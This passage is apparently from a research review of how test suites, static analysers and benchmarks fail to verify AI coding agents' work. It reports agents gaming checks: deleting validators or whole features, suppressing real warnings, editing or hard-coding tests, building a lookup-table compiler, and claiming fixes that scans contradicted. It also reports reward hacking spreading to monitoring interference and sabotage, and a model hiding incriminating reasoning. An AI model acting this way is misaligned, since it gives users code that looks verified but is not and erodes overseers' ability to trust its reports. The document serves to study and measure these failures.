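The deletion check also turned most of these removals into repairs, rather than leaving more defects in place. Under the stricter score, which requires the code to build and keep its feature, the repair rate was higher with the check by 15 percentage points for Haiku, 21 for Sonnet and 8 for Fable. The difference for Fable came from a few pull requests and is not statistically significant (p = 0.25). Nine of Fable's rewrites in one project didn't compile. The check also raised the cost per change by 13% to 42%, because agents needed more second attempts.

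Nine runs lost the feature even with the check on. In six, CodeAssure reported the deletion, but the agent didn't restore the file before its session ended. In two, CodeAssure failed to report the deletion, for reasons Wynter was still investigating. In the last one, Haiku emptied the file without deleting it, and the deletion check doesn't cover emptied files.

### The deleted validators

The later build and inspection covered 851 runs that the scorer had counted as repaired, including runs from a separate comparison with GitHub's Copilot code review. Of these, 75 failed. Fifty, all in Rust or C++, didn't compile, and four contained stubs in place of working code. The remaining 21, all in Python, did compile, which makes them the most instructive failures in the study.

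They came from two pull requests with the same kind of defect. A project may separate its *schema layer*, which describes what data should look like, from its *service layer*, which does the work, and forbid the first from importing the second. In both pull requests, the schema layer imported something from the service layer. An invented example shows how this can happen:

```python
from app.services.accounts import is_reserved   # breaks the layering rule

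class NewAccount(Schema):
    name: str

    @validator("name")
    def name_is_allowed(cls, value):
        if is_reserved(value):
            raise ValueError("This name is reserved")
        return value
```

The validator rejects reserved account names, and it needs the forbidden import to do so. A genuine fix would move the validation into the service layer, which is allowed to call `is_reserved`, so that the program still rejects those names. In the 21 runs, the agent deleted the validator, and no other code checked for reserved names. In the example, this would leave a class with only a `name` field and no need for the import. The layering violation would be gone, but anyone could register a reserved name.

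These edits passed every automatic check in the study. The test for the planted defect passed, the file still existed and contained code, it compiled, and a search for undefined names found nothing. Eight of the 21 edits were made with CodeAssure's deletion check switched on, but that check looks for missing or emptied files, and these files were neither. Wynter found the deletions by inspecting the edits.

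This is feature removal on a smaller scale, because the agent kept the file but removed the behaviour that the pull request had added to it. Wynter recommends extending the deletion check to functions and validators, which would catch these 21 cases. The extended check would still miss a validator if the agent kept its name but cut its body to `return value`.

A test that submits a reserved name would catch both versions. Wynter did not run the projects' tests, so the study does not show whether any existing test would have failed. Existing tests are unlikely to cover behaviour that a new pull request introduces, unless the pull request includes its own tests.

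### When the list of findings is incomplete

In one pull request, a shared function gained a required parameter, and four existing calls to it did not supply the new argument. CodeAssure reported only one of the four. Given that finding, Haiku fixed only the reported call in four of its five runs. CodeAssure then had nothing left to report, although three calls were still broken.

Without the findings, Haiku had repaired the same defect in all five runs, either by correcting every call or by giving the parameter a default value so that the old calls remained valid. Sonnet and Fable used a default value in every run, with or without the findings. So the incomplete report hurt only the smallest model, Haiku, which treated it as complete. Wynter has since changed CodeAssure to report all four calls.

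On the five correct pull requests, agents were right to stop when there were no findings. In all 75 runs with CodeAssure and its deletion check, CodeAssure reported nothing that needed action and the agents left the code alone. Agents working alone usually edited it: Haiku in 16 of 25 runs, Sonnet in all 25 and Fable in 20. In its other five runs, Fable deleted the feature. But the instructions differed between the two setups. An agent told to "review and fix any problems" may infer that problems exist, whereas an agent told to fix a list of findings has nothing to do when the list is empty. Wynter did not test both setups under the same instruction.

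Other tools often give incomplete reports too. Wynter ran nine free analysers on the same pull requests with their standard settings, and together they detected 8 of the 31 defects, so an agent using only those tools would have received no report on the other 23. CodeAssure detected all 31, at least in part, but Wynter had configured it with each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke. The result shows that writing down a project's rules is valuable, but not that CodeAssure is the better analyser in general. Pylint, a free Python tool, reported all four broken calls in the example above.

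### What the missing compiler leaves open

The agents in Wynter's study could read and edit files and use a shell, but they had no compiler and couldn't run tests. This gave them less feedback than agents usually get when checking their own work. Wynter built only the runs already scored as repaired, so nobody knows how many of the deletions would have compiled.

The removal rates may not apply to agents that can run a build. If other code refers to a deleted file, the build will probably fail, and an agent that could read the error might restore the file or delete the references. If nothing refers to the file yet, as with `greeting`, the build will pass. The experiment shows that agents often delete features when given only a list of rule violations, but it doesn't show how much a compiler would have reduced this.

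"Repaired" also has a limited meaning here, because Wynter did not test whether the features behaved correctly. In 94.8% of 748 runs, the scorer and the checker agreed on whether the defect was gone, but the same team built both, so this shows only that the two are consistent with each other. Nobody did a blinded audit of the edits.

Wynter's employer benefits from the headline comparison, in which CodeAssure's findings raised the stricter repair rate by 43 to 48 points. The agents given those findings also received different instructions and sometimes a second session. To limit bias, Wynter wrote the defects and their scoring rules before any run and published every run's outcome, although the edits are available only under a confidentiality agreement. The deletion-check experiment is more convincing because both workflows used the same agent, instructions and scorer. Its result is also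 less favorable to CodeAssure, because the product's other findings did little to prevent deletion.

### CodeCureAgent and the standard acceptance rule

Joos and colleagues tested the full loop, in which CodeCureAgent accepts an edit only if it passes the build, a repeat of the static analysis, and the tests. They ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on 1,000 SonarQube warnings from 106 Java projects, and it produced an edit that passed all three checks for 968 of them.

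One author inspected 291 cases by hand, one for each SonarQube rule in the data, to see how many of the edits were right. CodeCureAgent fixes warnings it classifies as real and suppresses those it classifies as false alarms, so the author had to check both the classification and the edit.

| CodeCureAgent's decision | Cases inspected | Decision right | Decision right and edit accepted | Edit also correct |
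|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault, so repair | 191 | 186 | 178 | 170 |
| False alarm, so suppress | 100 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Total | 291 | 267 (91.8%) | 259 (89.0%) | 251 (86.3%) |

In the hand-inspected sample, Joos and colleagues judged edits only where the decision had been right. The 89.0% they call plausible therefore leaves out any unjustified suppression that passed every check, even though the system accepted it. Only eight edits separate that figure from the 86.3% that were correct, but this small gap can make the loop look more reliable than it is.

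In the table's sample, CodeCureAgent suppressed 19 warnings that it should have repaired. The checks accepted 303 of the 304 suppressions in the whole experiment, so at least 18 of those 19 must have passed. Together with the eight incorrect repairs, that makes at least 26 wrong edits that the checks accepted. CodeCureAgent also tried to repair five false alarms, and any of those edits that passed would add to the total.

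On these figures, about 89% to 91% of the accepted edits in the sample were correct. More than half of the wrong ones were unjustified suppressions. The sample gives a rare rule the same weight as a common one, so the share of correct edits among ordinary warnings could differ. One annotator judged the edits, although the authors discussed unclear cases.

### Why most of the accepted repairs were right

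Several features of the task help explain why only 8 of the 178 accepted repairs were wrong. Most of the warnings were about code style or maintainability, and SonarQube's documentation often describes the required edit. When a rule requires removing an unused variable, for example, clearing the warning is very close to doing what the user wants. About half of all the edits changed a single line. The warnings were also in existing projects with passing tests, while Wynter's defects were in new features.

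CodeCureAgent's tools also can't create, rename or delete files, so the agent couldn't take the shortcut of deleting a file, which was the most common way of removing a feature in Wynter's study. It could still have deleted a file's contents or a single method.

Deciding first whether a warning is real probably helps too, because the agent can then avoid changing correct code to clear a false alarm. Joos and colleagues compared CodeCureAgent with three other repair tools that treat every warning as real. On the same 1,000 warnings, the best of the three produced acceptable edits for 67.6%. These tools also differ from CodeCureAgent in other ways, such as being unable to edit several files, so the decision accounts for only part of the difference.

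To decide, the agent checks whether the rule applies, whether the developer may have broken it on purpose, and whether the code can be fixed without breaking the program. In one project, SonarQube warned that a method passed two version numbers to another method in the wrong order. The agent looked up both methods and found that one was meant to return the opposite of the other's comparison, so the swapped order was intentional. It added a `//NOSONAR` comment explaining this.

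The order of the stages also matters. In the retry example in the previous section, every failed repair gave the agent another chance to silence the warning. CodeCureAgent decides whether a warning is real before it attempts a repair, and the repair stage cannot change that decision after repeated failures. Of the 696 warnings it classed as real, 31 ended without an accepted edit. Those 31 stay in the report, where a developer can still see them.

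The repair stage could still write `//NOSONAR` next to a real fault, and the acceptance rule would pass it. The low number of incorrect repairs suggests this was rare, at least with this model and these instructions.

### How unjustified suppressions got through

The decision is also the weak point, because the checks can't reveal a wrong one. They will normally all pass whether or not the warning was a false alarm, as with the suppression in `greeting`.

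The inspected sample contained 86 false alarms, of which CodeCureAgent suppressed 81 (94%), and 205 warnings that deserved a repair, of which it suppressed 19 (9%). It was therefore about 10 times as likely to suppress a false alarm as a warning that deserved a repair, so its decision to suppress is evidence of a false alarm. Passing the checks adds almost no further evidence, because all 81 justified suppressions passed and so did at least 18 of the 19 unjustified ones.

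A user who sees an accepted suppression is relying almost entirely on the model's judgement, which was right in 81% of the inspected suppressions. Joos and colleagues found 24 wrong decisions about whether to fix or suppress a warning. They trace almost half of these to the model contradicting information it already had, and another 11 to too little context or a badly documented rule. They regard the unjustified suppressions as missed repairs, which are less harmful than unwanted changes because they don't alter the program's behaviour. But a suppressed warning also disappears from later reports, so the next developer is less likely to find the fault.

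Joos and colleagues also removed the checks one at a time to see what each contributed. They counted a "false accept" whenever the reduced set of checks accepted an edit that the full set would have rejected.

| Checks in use | Edits that pass the full set | False accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Build, analysis and tests | 968 | None, by definition |
| Build and analysis | 961 | 9 |
| Build only | 861 | 123 |
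| None | 751 | 249 |

Repeating the analysis made much more difference than running the tests. This may be because most of the edits were small and didn't change behaviour, or because the tests didn't run the edited code. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also can't measure the errors that all three checks miss, since it uses the full set as the standard for the others. The first row is therefore zero by definition, although the hand inspection found errors there.

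Even in a successful repair, an agent can adjust its fix until the tests pass. One warning concerned a program that unpacked compressed files without limits, which leaves it open to a "zip bomb", a small file that expands to an enormous size. The agent added limits on size and compression ratio. Two tests then failed because their files exceeded the ratio limit, so the agent raised it until they passed. Joos and colleagues present this as a success, and the agent's first limit may well have been too strict. But the build, the analysis and those two tests don't show that the new limit would still stop a zip bomb.

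### What happens without a build or tests

Sorald, one of the three tools in that comparison, shows how much can go wrong when clearing the warning is the only goal. It applies a fixed template for each of 30 SonarQube rules and is neither an agent nor built on a language model. *On the need to perform comprehensive evaluations of automated program repair benchmarks* (Liyanage, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sorald cleared 3,423 of 3,529 violations (97.0%) in 2,393 Java snippets from the programming site Stack Overflow.

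They then ran 8,212 automatically generated tests, all of which had passed on the original code, and 1,962 failed. In 1,694 of the failures, a test tried to use something that Sorald had made private. One SonarQube rule requires a private constructor in classes that contain only shared helper methods, so that other code cannot create objects from them. Many of the tests tried to create such objects. Some of these failures may therefore result from the change that the rule asked for, although the same edit also stopped some dependent classes from compiling.

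Other failures are harder to excuse, including 189 failed tests from 61 files that no longer compiled after Sorald's edits. Another 78 tests failed because the code behaved differently from before. Liyanage and colleagues found that one of the main causes was that Sorald had removed all the original code in a file, which cleared the violation by leaving nothing to analyse. Sorald uses templates, so feature removal can evidently arise without any intent to satisfy a checker, as long as a method clears warnings and a measure counts them.

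### Counting suppressions separately

Few experiments report how many warnings an agent fixed and how many it suppressed, but Pohle's does. His agents left an average of 409 suppression comments, of which he judged 383 necessary and 26 avoidable. If each comment covers one error, the agents suppressed about 65% of the 633 type errors that the abstract describes as resolved.

A suppression is "necessary" here if the agent couldn't have removed the error without changing what the program does, so the category includes real bugs as well as valid code. The published totals don't separate the two, so the number of necessary suppressions shows how much work the agents left for later, but not how many bugs the comments hide. In some avoidable cases, an agent suppressed an error at several places where the code used a value, when one correction at the source would have cleared them all.

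A benchmark can also be designed not to count suppression as a repair. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 307 tasks in 43 real projects. Each task required them to upgrade a software package with known security vulnerabilities. A separate program then installed the packages, built the project, ran the tests and scanned again for the vulnerabilities. The scanner can normally read a file listing vulnerabilities to ignore, but the final scan disregarded that file. A previously passing test that was now missing or skipped counted as a failure.

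This design allows the ordinary checks to be compared with an independent result. When Claude Code worked without access to the scanner, 93.8% of its attempts passed the installation, build and test checks, but only 59.6% also removed the vulnerabilities. Most of the difference came from attempts that left a vulnerable version in place, which rarely breaks anything because the old package already works with the project.

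Counts calculated from the published percentages show that Claude Code removed the targeted vulnerabilities in 195 tasks, and the project installed, built and passed its tests in 183 of them (94%). It left at least one vulnerability in the other 112 tasks, and 105 of those (also 94%) passed the same checks. The likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, so for these attempts, passing the checks gave almost no information about whether the agent had done what the user asked.

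The agent's own report was unreliable too. In 70 of its 124 failed attempts, it claimed to have fixed vulnerabilities that the final scan still found. It may not have known these claims were false. In 64 of the failures it had upgraded to a version that was still vulnerable, and without the scanner it had to find a safe version from public sources. When Pasiunaite and colleagues gave Claude Code the scan results and the recommended version, 77.5% of its attempts passed every check. In some of the remaining failures, the agent avoided a difficult upgrade by choosing a smaller one that removed only some of the vulnerabilities, or by making no change.

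All but one of the authors work only for Snyk, the company that makes the scanner, and the other has a joint affiliation. Snyk's repair agent came first in the comparison, with 90.2%. Databases disagree about which versions are safe, so some upgrades that Snyk's scanner rejected might have passed another scanner. Fewer of the 112 may therefore be real failures, but the build and the tests would be no better at finding those that remained.

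## Experiments on passing tests without meeting the specification

The agents in the VulnBump tasks may not have known that their passing results were misleading. An ordinary benchmark can't measure whether an agent will knowingly pass a test without completing the task, because a workaround that satisfies the test scores the same as a solution. Researchers have tried to detect such workarounds by writing tests that no correct program can pass, and by hiding extra tests from the agent and measuring how far its score drops on them.

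### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from existing benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the written task. The "one-off" variant changes one expected value, for example to 5 when the right answer is 4. The "conflicting" variant keeps the correct test and adds a copy with a different answer, so the suite requires both 4 and 5. For `greeting`, a one-off change would make a test expect an empty string for an unknown id, although the specification requires the "not found" error.

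A program that meets the specification fails both test suites, so Zhong and colleagues count every pass as a violation and call the pass rate the cheating rate.

Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests. To check the changes, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on the known correct solution and on the unchanged code, and dropped any task where either passed. This left 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects. Another 103 tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic problems, and did not get the same check because they had no standard solutions.

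The eight models could read and edit the tests and submit up to 10 times. After each failed submission, they learned which tests had failed. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. GPT-5's rate of passing tests without meeting the specification depended heavily on the conditions.

| Tasks and conditions for GPT-5 | Impossible tasks passed |
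|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off, strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting, strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting, looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting, strict instructions and a way to hand the task back | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off, strict instructions | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting, loose instructions | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting, strict instructions | 1% |

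The simplest way to pass was to edit the tests, which Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did in more than 79% of their passes on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. In other passes, models left the tests alone and wrote code that recognised a particular test, changed its answer between identical calls, or interfered with how the program compares values. GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, each in more than 14% of their passes.

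Making the tests read-only therefore helped most with models that mainly edited them, such as Claude Opus 4.1, and did not prevent the other methods. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

These results give some support to the possibility, raised in the previous sections, that repeated failures may push an agent towards silencing a warning. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the pass rate from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks, and from 33% to 38% on the conflicting versions, which are impossible to solve. With one submission, a pass was 2.4 times as likely on an original task as on a conflicting one. With several, it was 2.2 times as likely, which makes each pass slightly weaker evidence of a genuine fix.

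### Gaming or obeying

An agent that follows an altered test may be doing what it thinks the user wants. The loosest instructions asked for a function that matches the specification and passes all the tests. No function could do both, so the agent had to choose. Programmers often treat a project's existing tests as the more exact statement of what the code should do. The strict instructions gave the specification priority, and GPT-5 then almost stopped passing the altered tests on LiveCodeBench. Most of its earlier passes look like a choice between conflicting instructions. The passes by o3 are harder to excuse, because it still passed 33% of the time under the strict instructions.

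Cheating is harder to establish in the one-off tasks, because an agent can write code that consistently follows the altered test. One task asked for a change to the web framework Django so that its MySQL code would use the current names of two connection settings instead of the outdated ones. The altered test passed only if the outdated name took precedence when a user supplied both. Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

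The conflicting tasks don't allow that reading, because their tests require two different answers for the same input and no consistent behaviour can satisfy both. To pass, the agent has to change the tests or write code that behaves differently for no reason given in the specification. GPT-5's 54% on these tasks is therefore better evidence of gaming than its 76% on the one-off tasks.

Even the 54% comes from an experiment in which agents could not stop early. The instructions told them to stop if they found a bad test, but the experiment required a fixed number of turns and kept returning failures. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by asking for a person to intervene, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option barely reduced performance on the solvable tasks. A self-checking loop removes the same option if its script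 refuses to let an agent finish until the checks pass.

A general instruction not to cheat may reduce cheating less than an instruction on what to do about a bad test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces results from a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. With the original prompt, 80% of attempts involved reward hacking. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the figure at 80%, and asking the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95%. METR used different tasks from Zhong and colleagues, so the comparison is only suggestive.

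The cheating rate measures how often an agent games the tests when honest work cannot pass them, not the share of its ordinary passes that are gamed. Nobody has measured how often honest work cannot pass real test suites. The rate counts only successful workarounds, so a model that tries to cheat and fails scores the same as one that never tries. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easy, and suggest that an agent may need to understand the code before it can take a shortcut.

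### Tests that the agent never sees

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents consistent tests and measured how far their scores overstated what they had built. Each of the 30 tasks asks for a complete system, from a JSON parser with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. A held-out suite checks the features in combination. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, and a held-out test may need all three in one query. The specification includes a warning that features will be used together, and the reference solution passes both suites.

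The score is a version of the evaluation gap defined earlier, calculated for each program from the shares of visible and held-out tests it passes. Zhao and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. They used an outer loop to prompt the agents repeatedly for a better version of the program. In most settings, the programs passed close to 100% of the visible tests. For Claude Code, the gap was about 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies tested.

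The gap grew with the length of the reference solution. Its 90th percentile, the level that one run in 10 exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no held-out test. Length alone predicts the gap poorly (R² = 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the connections between features, which increase faster than the number of features. But agents on the long tasks also have fewer visible tests per line of code to guide them, which could also explain the trend. The short tasks average 53 visible tests and the long ones 54, although the reference solutions for the long tasks are about nine times as long. The short tasks therefore have one visible test for every 96 lines of the reference solution, and the long tasks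 have one for every 844. The experiment can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of length itself.

Adding visible tests for combined features had mixed results. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. That task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth 9 points in a single run, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. Several other tasks hardly changed, perhaps because the agents could not build the combinations even when they could see the tests for them.

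The gap also persisted in longer searches. In an earlier version of the work, agents optimised code against a public performance measure, such as the speed of one GPU routine, while Zhao and colleagues privately measured the benefit in realistic use. For the GPU routines, the difference between the public and private success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Some of that difference may not be due to cheating, since a faster routine does not necessarily make a whole program faster.

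### What the gap is made of

In the most blatant exploit, on the C compiler task, Codex built a table of precomputed outputs for the visible test programs and a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked them up. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests, the outer loop chose it over the real compiler.

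Deliberate exploits like this were rare. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the generated programs by type, a much larger share had features that worked separately but failed together, or missed unusual cases. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of its held-out tests. Its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table, because the agent had written each feature separately, with no shared record of the columns. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate, but they still call the 65-point difference between the two scores a "reward hacking gap".

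Another SpecBench case shows why that name is too strong. In an unrelated project, Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler, using a standard test suite to guide development. On SpecBench's compiler task, this compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The gap can't have come from gaming the visible tests, because they weren't used to develop the compiler. Almost all the failures involved invalid programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments, and the suite used in development contained only valid programs.

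Of the 299 held-out compiler tests, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid programs. A compiler that handled every valid program perfectly but rejected nothing would therefore show a gap of about 20 points on this task. This is a real defect that the user would want to know about, and it is the failure Sion and April describe, in which tests cover only what someone thought of.

The difference in what the two benchmarks measure also helps explain why their results seem to conflict. Zhong and colleagues generally found higher cheating rates in more capable models, though Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in more capable models. Both results can hold for the same model, because a more capable model is probably better at finding a workaround when nothing else can pass and at making the parts of a large program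 fit together.

### Developers' own figures

The rates in *ImpossibleBench* describe models from 2025, and developers have since published their own. Anthropic tests its models on coding problems that have no honest solution, with and without an instruction against reward hacking. The rates of attempted or successful hacking below come from *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and from the technology site allthings.how for Claude Opus 4.7.

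| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 hacked as often as its predecessor by default and a third as often when told not to. As with GPT-5, the improvement was in following an instruction that many users will never think to give. All six figures are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per cell. If that is the sample size, the difference between 45% and 37.5% is three attempts. Such figures can also be wrong. Anthropic (2025) had to correct the impossible-task numbers in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

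OpenAI reports testing whether GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would exceed its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. This result is encouraging about scope, but it doesn't measure how often Astra games tests, because an agent can hard-code the answer to a test while staying within scope.

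OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers "oversight gaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the evaluation. OpenAI detects this from the model's written reasoning, but found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. A drop in detected gaming could therefore partly reflect the model writing less of it down. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

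Outside evaluators have seen high rates of cheating on tasks that were not designed to be impossible. Rogero reports that METR found Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same setup, and METR did not treat the results as a robust measure of what Sol could do.

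Good results on a developer's own tests may also not predict behaviour elsewhere. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added a security exercise that is misconfigured so that it cannot be solved within the permitted scope.

### When passing the tests is the reward

The benchmarks above test finished models, whose behaviour comes partly from training. If training rewards a model whenever the test suite passes, it reinforces gaming the tests as well as genuine fixes. It will tend to reinforce gaming more if gaming passes the tests more often, as silencing the warning did in the retry example.

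Rogero cites evidence of this from Alibaba's Qwen team, which compared training with and without a filter that blocked known ways of cheating. When the team blocked certain GitHub actions, the agents tried to get round the block with other commands.

Zhao and colleagues cite two further results from 2026. Thaman found exploit rates of 0.6% in models without reinforcement learning after the initial training and 13.9% in models with it. Rogero describes this more cautiously, as an association. Khalifa and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced severe reward hacking when only 1% of the examples a model had previously learned to imitate involved cheating.

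None of these rates shows what a model is aiming at. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) opens with a known example. A game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run right whether or not the coin was there, but its training score was the same as if it had learned to seek the coin. A coding model that passes tests may likewise have learned either to do what users ask or to satisfy whatever grades it, and these lead to different behaviour only when the user's request and the grader conflict.

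Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and Apollo Research, created that conflict in OpenAI's model o3. According to Rogero, they trained the model to hold beliefs about what users and developers want and about what the grading program rewards, then observed which it followed when the two disagreed. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. This comes closer to measuring intent than either benchmark does, though it concerns one model with artificially added beliefs.

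Reward hacking may have consequences beyond code. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of it in production reinforcement learning, the kind it uses to train its own models. According to Rogero's summary, learning to reward hack sharply increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who checked only conversations would have missed it.

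A method called *inoculation prompting* worked better. During training, the developer tells the model that reward hacking is acceptable, so a model that games a test is following its instructions and does not learn to disobey. The code that passes can still be as wrong as before. Rogero adds that nobody understands well why the method works, and cites a 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues. *Conditional Misalignment* reports that common interventions can leave the bad behaviour in place, hidden until a particular context triggers it.

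## Studies of the tests agents write for their own code

Zhong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues studied agents that had to pass tests someone else had written. Feature requests often come without tests, so the agent writes its own and stops when they pass. If the code then fails held-out tests, the earlier pass was a *false green*. Several studies from late 2026 ran held-out tests on such work, and their results can be used to estimate the likelihood ratio of a pass on self-written tests.

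### Green and red results on the same stage

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 73 tasks taken from the histories of 53 open-source projects. Each task follows one feature as its developers extended it over 2 to 10 stages, and the tasks have 263 stages in all. In one task, the agent must first write a function that starts a run, then write one that also waits for the run to finish, and then add file uploads. At each stage, the agent receives a written specification that includes the names and signatures the new code must use. It builds on its own earlier code, runs any tests it chooses and decides when the stage is done.

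Wang and colleagues then ran hidden tests without telling the agent the results. The figures below are for the *fail-to-pass tests*, which fail on the project's code before the developers' change and pass after it. Ten agents attempted every stage, and their code passed these tests in 50.4% of attempts.

A stage "ends green" if the last test command the agent ran in it passed. That command could include the project's existing tests as well as the agent's own. Of the stages, 73.8% ended green, and 52.7% of those passed the hidden tests. Among the stages that ended red, 45.2% passed them. A green result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so it gives almost no information about whether a stage passed the hidden tests.

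A hard stage could affect both the agent's tests and the hidden ones, so Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task. In 161 groups, some agents ended green and others ended red. The average hidden-test pass rate was 52.9% for the green attempts and 47.9% for the red ones, and the paper gives no confidence interval for the difference. Claude Opus 5.5, which completed the most features, had overall pass rates of 68.6% after green and 68.1% after red. Kimi K3 did slightly better after red (48.0%) than after green (44.9%).

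The labels are a weak point. Three language models assigned them from the agents' logs, and a human annotator agreed with their majority label on 163 of 179 stages. Only 14% of stages ended red, so mislabelling a modest number of green stages as red could make a real difference look smaller.

### Why false greens rise after a failed stage

Wang and colleagues found that 28.7% of green self-test results were false after a stage that had passed, compared with 75.5% after a stage that had failed. They conclude that self-tests are least reliable right after a failure, but their figures fit a different explanation better. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

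| Stages | Pass the hidden tests | Pass, among those ending green | Likelihood ratio of green |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.4% | 52.7% | 1.10 |
| After a passed stage | 70.2% | 71.3% | 1.05 |
| After a failed stage | 22.6% | 24.5% | 1.11 |

The tests were about equally uninformative in both situations, but the code was wrong more often after a failed stage. The agent is then building on broken code, so most of its results are wrong whatever its tests show. If the tests had been as informative as the search for suppression comments in the earlier example (a likelihood ratio of 9), 72% of the green stages after a failure would have been correct.

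In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, which suggests that noticing errors is harder than repairing them, though the errors that agents notice may also be easier to repair. The agents also did not test more after a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its tool calls on testing after both passed and failed stages, as one would expect if its own tests had passed in both cases.

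### Failures that agents dismiss

Agents also ended 367 stages with a test still failing. In 321 of these (87.5%), the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. An agent can easily check the second claim by running the same test on the code as it stood when the stage began, but agents had done this in only 23 of the 321 cases (7.2%).

Some of the other 298 dismissals were probably right, since nearly half of the red stages passed the hidden tests. Wang and colleagues don't report how many dismissals were mistaken. The final red results also reflect a selection effect. If an agent repairs the failures it considers real and leaves the ones it considers irrelevant, the red results that remain are mostly ones it considered irrelevant. A final red result would then be weak evidence of a fault, even if the agent's tests had caught many faults earlier.

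In a long task, running a test on the starting code doesn't always show whether the agent caused a failure. From the second stage onwards, the starting code includes the agent's own earlier work. A test that already failed there may have failed because of a mistake the agent made in the previous stage, and the agent would still be responsible for it.

### Tests that cover every requirement

In 68.4% of stages, the agent's checks exercised every acceptance criterion in the specification, which suggests that poor coverage doesn't fully explain the false greens. On the same stage of the same task, the hidden-test pass rate averaged 50.4% when the checks exercised every criterion and 38.5% when they exercised only some. That 12-point gap is more than twice the gap between green and red, so what the checks exercised was a better guide to the hidden-test results than whether they passed. This doesn't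 prove that wider testing improved the code, since a more capable agent may both test more widely and write better code.

Even so, 45% of the stages with full coverage failed. In most of those (62%), the agent was building on an earlier failure it hadn't noticed. Wang and colleagues looked separately at 239 false greens where the checks covered every criterion and the stage was either the first or followed one that had passed. In 54.4% of these, the agent had the logic wrong or had misread the specification, and in another 24.3% it had missed a case or finished only part of the work. A test can cover the right requirement and still check for the wrong answer, as in the misreading that Sion and April describe.

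The first author also checked whether the hidden tests were fair, by examining a random sample of 60 such conflicts and asking whether the agent could have known about the first expectation its code failed to meet. Of these expectations, 34 were explicit in the specifications, 12 were implied by them, and 14 followed from the project's existing code. All 60 therefore had a basis in material the agent could see, although this is the judgement of one author of the benchmark.

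A simpler kind of mistake is a wrong name. Suppose a specification names a function `greeting` and the agent writes `greet`. The agent's own tests will call `greet` and pass, but any other code that calls `greeting` will fail. Of the 1,304 failed stages, 228 failed because the hidden tests would not compile against the agent's code. A missing name, a wrong type or a duplicate declaration caused 61% of those failures. About three-quarters of the missing names appeared in the current specification or an earlier one.

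### Test suites written from the specification alone

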